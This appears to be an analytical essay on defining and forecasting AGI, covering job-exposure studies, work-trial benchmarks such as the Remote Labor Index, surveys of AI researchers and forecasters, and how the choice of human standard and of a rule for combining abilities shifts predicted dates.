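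Mollick found the same difference between a task and a job after asking Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would make at least $20,000 a year. The model read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a service to tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, thought the plan would have been impressive from a team of MBA students. But the experiment stopped before the model had to find and keep customers, so it didn't test whether the model could run the business it had planned.

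When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the job usually changes. Brand and Burnham expect workers to spend more time planning, delegating and checking. If AI did 80% of the work in an occupation, one person could in principle do what five did before. Employment would fall by 80% if customers wanted the same amount of work, but would not fall if lower prices led them to want five times as much.

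Dominski and colleagues found that American occupations whose exposure to AI rose more did not lose employment overall, relative to other occupations, between early 2023 and early 2026. But the number of workers under 30 in them fell by about 8% for every 12-point rise on a 100-point scale of exposure, while graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs. They don't claim that AI caused these changes. The pattern would make sense if AI mostly took over the simpler tasks on which beginners learn a job, making the occupation harder to enter without eliminating it.

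### A target that moves

If work loses value once machines can do it, a definition of AGI based on valuable work keeps changing. Togelius adds that the definition depends on time and place. A language model sent back a thousand years with a computer and a battery would have little economic use, because most people needed help milking cows and harvesting wheat. So the same machine could count as AGI in one economy but not in another.

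According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to early 2026 and found that demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' qualifications, experience and ratings became worse predictors of who got hired, while their hourly rates became better predictors. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills and that AI-related projects had larger budgets.

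One answer is to tie the definition to paid work as of a particular date. The Remote Labor Index already does this in effect, because it uses a fixed set of projects and records what clients paid for them. A fixed set makes progress measurable, but a system could complete every project in it and still be unable to do the work that later replaced those projects.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. Electronic calculators replaced people who did sums for a living but could not do the jobs those people took next, because calculators lacked their general mental skills. An AI able to do all current remote work would probably have many of those skills, and so could do new jobs as they appeared. They add that this holds only if the AI has not been fitted too closely to the test, and the drop in scores on Mercor's extended set suggests that this condition matters. Researchers could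 test the argument by adding kinds of project that did not exist when a model was trained. If the model's score held up, Togelius's objection would be much weaker.

4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* offers a different defence. It accepts that general intelligence may not be a coherent scientific idea, but compares AGI to a word processor, which is a useful product category even though it can't do everything that involves words. AGI would be a product that could do enough intellectual tasks for people to use it instead of hiring someone. This definition answers the objection that nobody can list every valuable task, but the benchmark would still change as AI changed the work people are hired to do, just as word processors changed what secretaries did.

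### What work trials and cognitive tests each leave out

GPT-5 has taken all three kinds of test, with very different results.

| Test | Human standard | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| CHC-based definition of AGI | One idealised, well-educated adult | 57% |
| GDPval | Experienced professionals in 44 occupations | 39.0% |
| Remote Labor Index | Freelance specialists in 23 categories | 1.7% |

The two percentages use different units, so comparing them does not show that GPT-5 was closer to an educated adult than to a professional. But nobody could have predicted the 1.7% from the 57%. A trial on paid work shows whether a system can combine its abilities, use the right software and deliver files that open, none of which a test of separate abilities requires.

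Work trials also allow comparisons of cost, which a pass mark on a reasoning test does not. The Center for AI Safety set a budget of $150 per project for Fable 5. Only 15.8% of the model's projects were acceptable, so each acceptable one would have cost about $950 if every attempt had used the full budget. The professionals charged an average of $633. The model's real costs were lower than $950 per acceptable project because many attempts did not use the full budget.

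Cognitive tests are better than work projects for finding out why a system fails. An agent might produce a poor floor plan because of weak vision, bad planning or unsuitable software. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents' inability to check their own work, especially in projects with complex images or sound, but it is hard to tell from a finished project whether the agent had trouble seeing or reasoning. Haznitrama and colleagues could separate the two by giving models the same puzzle as a picture and as text.

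## How the choice of human standard changes AGI forecasts

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive range from 2027 to the next century. This is partly because forecasters compare AI with different people, but that explains less of the range than one might expect. The choice of respondents, the survey date and small changes in wording can each move the forecast by a decade or more.

### Every task and every occupation

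In October 2023, AI Impacts questioned 2,778 published AI researchers for its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports that some respondents estimated when unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", while others estimated when machines could do this for every occupation. Averaging the respondents' probabilities gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

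The 69-year gap is strange because occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task, they should almost immediately be able to do every occupation. Earlier surveys also found a similar gap, according to the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025).

| Survey | Even odds for every task | Even odds for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
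| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The choice of human standard can't explain the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations, since both questions refer to "human workers". Differences between the two groups of researchers can't explain it either, because AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, as its *FAQ* on the survey explains. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows the same gap in the raw answers, so the averaging isn't responsible. Among researchers who gave the number of years until a 50% chance, the median was 20 years for tasks and 70 for occupations. Among those who gave the probability for a fixed period, the median was 50% for tasks within 40 years, but only 10% for occupations within 50.

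Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because lowering a 50% chance to 10% would require respondents to think a major disruption at least 80% likely. Some respondents may have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions told them not to.

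The order of the questions may also matter. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. These questions would remind them that the date depends on the hardest job, while people answering about "every task" may have had a typical task in mind. Researchers could test this by asking some respondents to name the hardest task before giving a date.

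The form of the question also had a large effect. Respondents who chose a year for each probability gave a 50% chance of reaching the task milestone within 17 years, compared with 34 years for those who chose a probability for each year.

Readers mostly hear about the earlier date, which is for tasks. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found seven that reported at least one of the dates, six of which gave only the earlier one. Later accounts can also mix up the human standards. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) discusses the 69-year gap but describes the 2047 milestone as doing most professions as well as a typical human. That definition, from an older survey, is much easier to meet than beating workers at every task.

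### Current forecasts and their standards

Shane Legg gives even odds that minimal AGI, which would match most people on typical cognitive tasks, will arrive by 2028. The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI, which would also match the achievements of exceptional people, three to six years after that.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a more detailed standard. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. It must also cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median forecast for when a system will meet this standard was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy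 in a forecasting tournament, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

These dates are forecasts of when most of the institute's panel will agree that AGI exists, assuming that happens before 2100. The median expert thought such agreement 80% likely, so the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). Experts put the conditional 50% point at 2050 and the 75% point at 2065, so that would be in the late 2050s. A panelist might also expect AGI several years before most colleagues agree that it exists. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* objected that it had reported such predictions about the panel's future opinions as ordinary probabilities, and the institute corrected this.

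Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), of the AI Futures Project, use a higher human standard and forecast a much earlier date. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they give a 35–65% chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

The forecasting website Metaculus has two AGI questions, each with a fixed list of tests. Its median date is September 2027 for a "weakly general" system and November 2030 for a "general" one. According to a mirror of the second question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a single system must pass every test, and at least some people must be able to do so. One test is a two-hour conversation, with images and audio, in which judges ask hard questions to find out whether they are talking to a machine. Another involves assembling a complicated model car, so the question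 covers some physical skill, unlike the standards that Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute use.

| Forecast | Human standard | Breadth of tasks | Respondents | Date asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, minimal AGI | Most people | Typical cognitive tasks | Legg | Late 2025 | Even odds by 2028 |
| Legg, full AGI | Exceptional people included | All of human cognition | Legg | Late 2025 | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
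| Metaculus, "weakly general" | Set by each test | A short list of tests | About 1,800 forecasters | Second half of 2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general" | At least some people can pass | A harder list, with some physical skill | About 1,900 forecasters | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Experts; superforecasters | April–May 2026 | 2050; 2047 (both conditional) |
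| Lifland and colleagues | Top experts | Virtually all white-collar tasks | The post's authors | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Grace and colleagues, tasks | "Human workers" | Every task | 1,714 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues, occupations | "Human workers" | Every occupation | 774 AI researchers | October 2023 | 2116 |

### Separating the standard from the forecaster

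The human standard probably doesn't explain most of these differences, because higher standards don't always have later dates. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to beat top experts around 2027, while the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects AI to beat the 90th percentile around 2050. Other parts of the panel's definition, such as the limit on cost and the need for most panelists to agree, make its date later, but they seem unlikely to account for two decades.

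Comparing one forecaster's answers for two standards is a fairer way to measure the effect of the standard. Legg's answers differ by three to six years. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives even odds that less than four years will separate AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs from AI that clearly surpasses the greatest geniuses in nine fields out of ten. The medians for Metaculus's two questions are about three years apart, although some people answered only one.

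The gap between forecasts can be much larger when the tasks change as well as the human standard. The experts who gave 2050 for AGI also expected AI to succeed at least 80% of the time on eight-hour software tasks by 2030. Their forecast for every mainly non-physical occupation was therefore 20 years later than their forecast for one kind of work. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the human standard. Doing so would require randomly assigning forecasters to different standards for the same list of tasks.

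Different groups also give different answers about the same standard. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 50% chance was 2040 among participants in an AGI conference and 2050 among a group of the most-cited AI researchers. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) suggests that people who choose to study AGI may be predisposed to expect it early. The same could be true of people who join an organisation to forecast it.

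Forecasts also change over time. The 2023 survey's date for every task was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's, although the wording was the same. For Metaculus's "general" question, the median was 2055 in January 2022 and 2033 in June 2025, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). It was still 2033 in February 2026, in a copy saved by Longterm Wiki, and has since moved to 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) points out that such a shift may not mean individuals changed their minds, because different people may have been forecasting. That post follows individuals, and finds that two of the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Legg, by contrast, gave the same date, 2028, in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast.

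The panel answered in April and May 2026, six months before Lifland and colleagues. The main new evidence the later group had was METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as before. In August, they had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, then gave even odds that a company would prefer AI researchers to the best human ones before 2029. By November, all the authors thought this likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo therefore moved his date by a year or two in response to the new evidence, whereas these authors and the panel differ by about two decades. So most of that gap seems to come from who was forecasting, although the panel might also give earlier dates now.

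The 2023 survey is already a poor guide to current opinion. Its respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems worthy of top mathematics journals within 22 years. By late 2026, GPT-6 Astra had helped prove results about prime numbers that specialists had been unable to prove for years.

### Why the weakest ability decides the date

Suppose that an AI system reaches the human standard in nine of ten abilities in 2027, and that its score on the tenth rises steadily from zero in 2027 to the human standard in 2035. If all ten abilities have equal weight, and scores above the human standard earn no extra credit, the date of AGI depends on the rule for combining the ten scores.

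| Rule | Date of AGI |
|---|---|
| Human level in most abilities | 2027 |
| Average score of at least 90% | 2027 |
| Average score of at least 95% | 2031 |
| Human level in every ability | 2035 |

Under the last rule, the date is simply the latest of the ten:

date of AGI = max(t₁, t₂, …, t₁₀)

Here t₁ to t₁₀ are the years in which the system reaches human level in each ability. The answer would still be 2035 if the system reached human level in the first nine by 2026 or not until 2034. Speeding up work on the tenth by two years would change the answer to 2033.

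This also limits the effect of choosing a different human standard. Suppose AI takes five years longer to match top experts than typical adults on each of the first nine abilities, and one year longer on the tenth. The date then moves from 2027 to 2032 under the "most abilities" rule, but only from 2035 to 2036 under the "every ability" rule.

Uncertainty about dates makes a standard that requires every ability even more demanding. Suppose a forecaster's best guess for each of the ten abilities is 2030, with a standard deviation of four years. If the dates are independent, the chance of having all ten by 2030 is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Even odds of having all ten require about a 93% chance for each, which pushes the date to 2036. With 100 independent abilities, the date would be about 2040. The dates are probably not independent, since one breakthrough could improve many abilities at once.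 If they always moved together, the date would stay at 2030. But a forecaster who considers only a typical ability will usually give too early a date for all of them.

Requiring AI to automate nearly all human tasks, rather than most of them, can push a forecast back by decades. In a 2018 survey of people at three AI conferences, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked when AI would be able to automate different shares of the tasks people are paid to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* reports that the median forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to automate 90% of these tasks within 25 years and 99% within 50 years.

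Definitions often allow a few exceptions to avoid this problem, but whether that helps depends on how many tasks need the missing ability. If the tenth ability is judging music by ear, a system might manage "virtually all tasks" in 2027. It would still fail the Forecasting Research Institute's standard until 2035, because that standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and music producers use this ability in much of their work. If the tenth ability is remembering months of earlier work, the system would probably meet neither standard before 2035, because most professional jobs need that ability.
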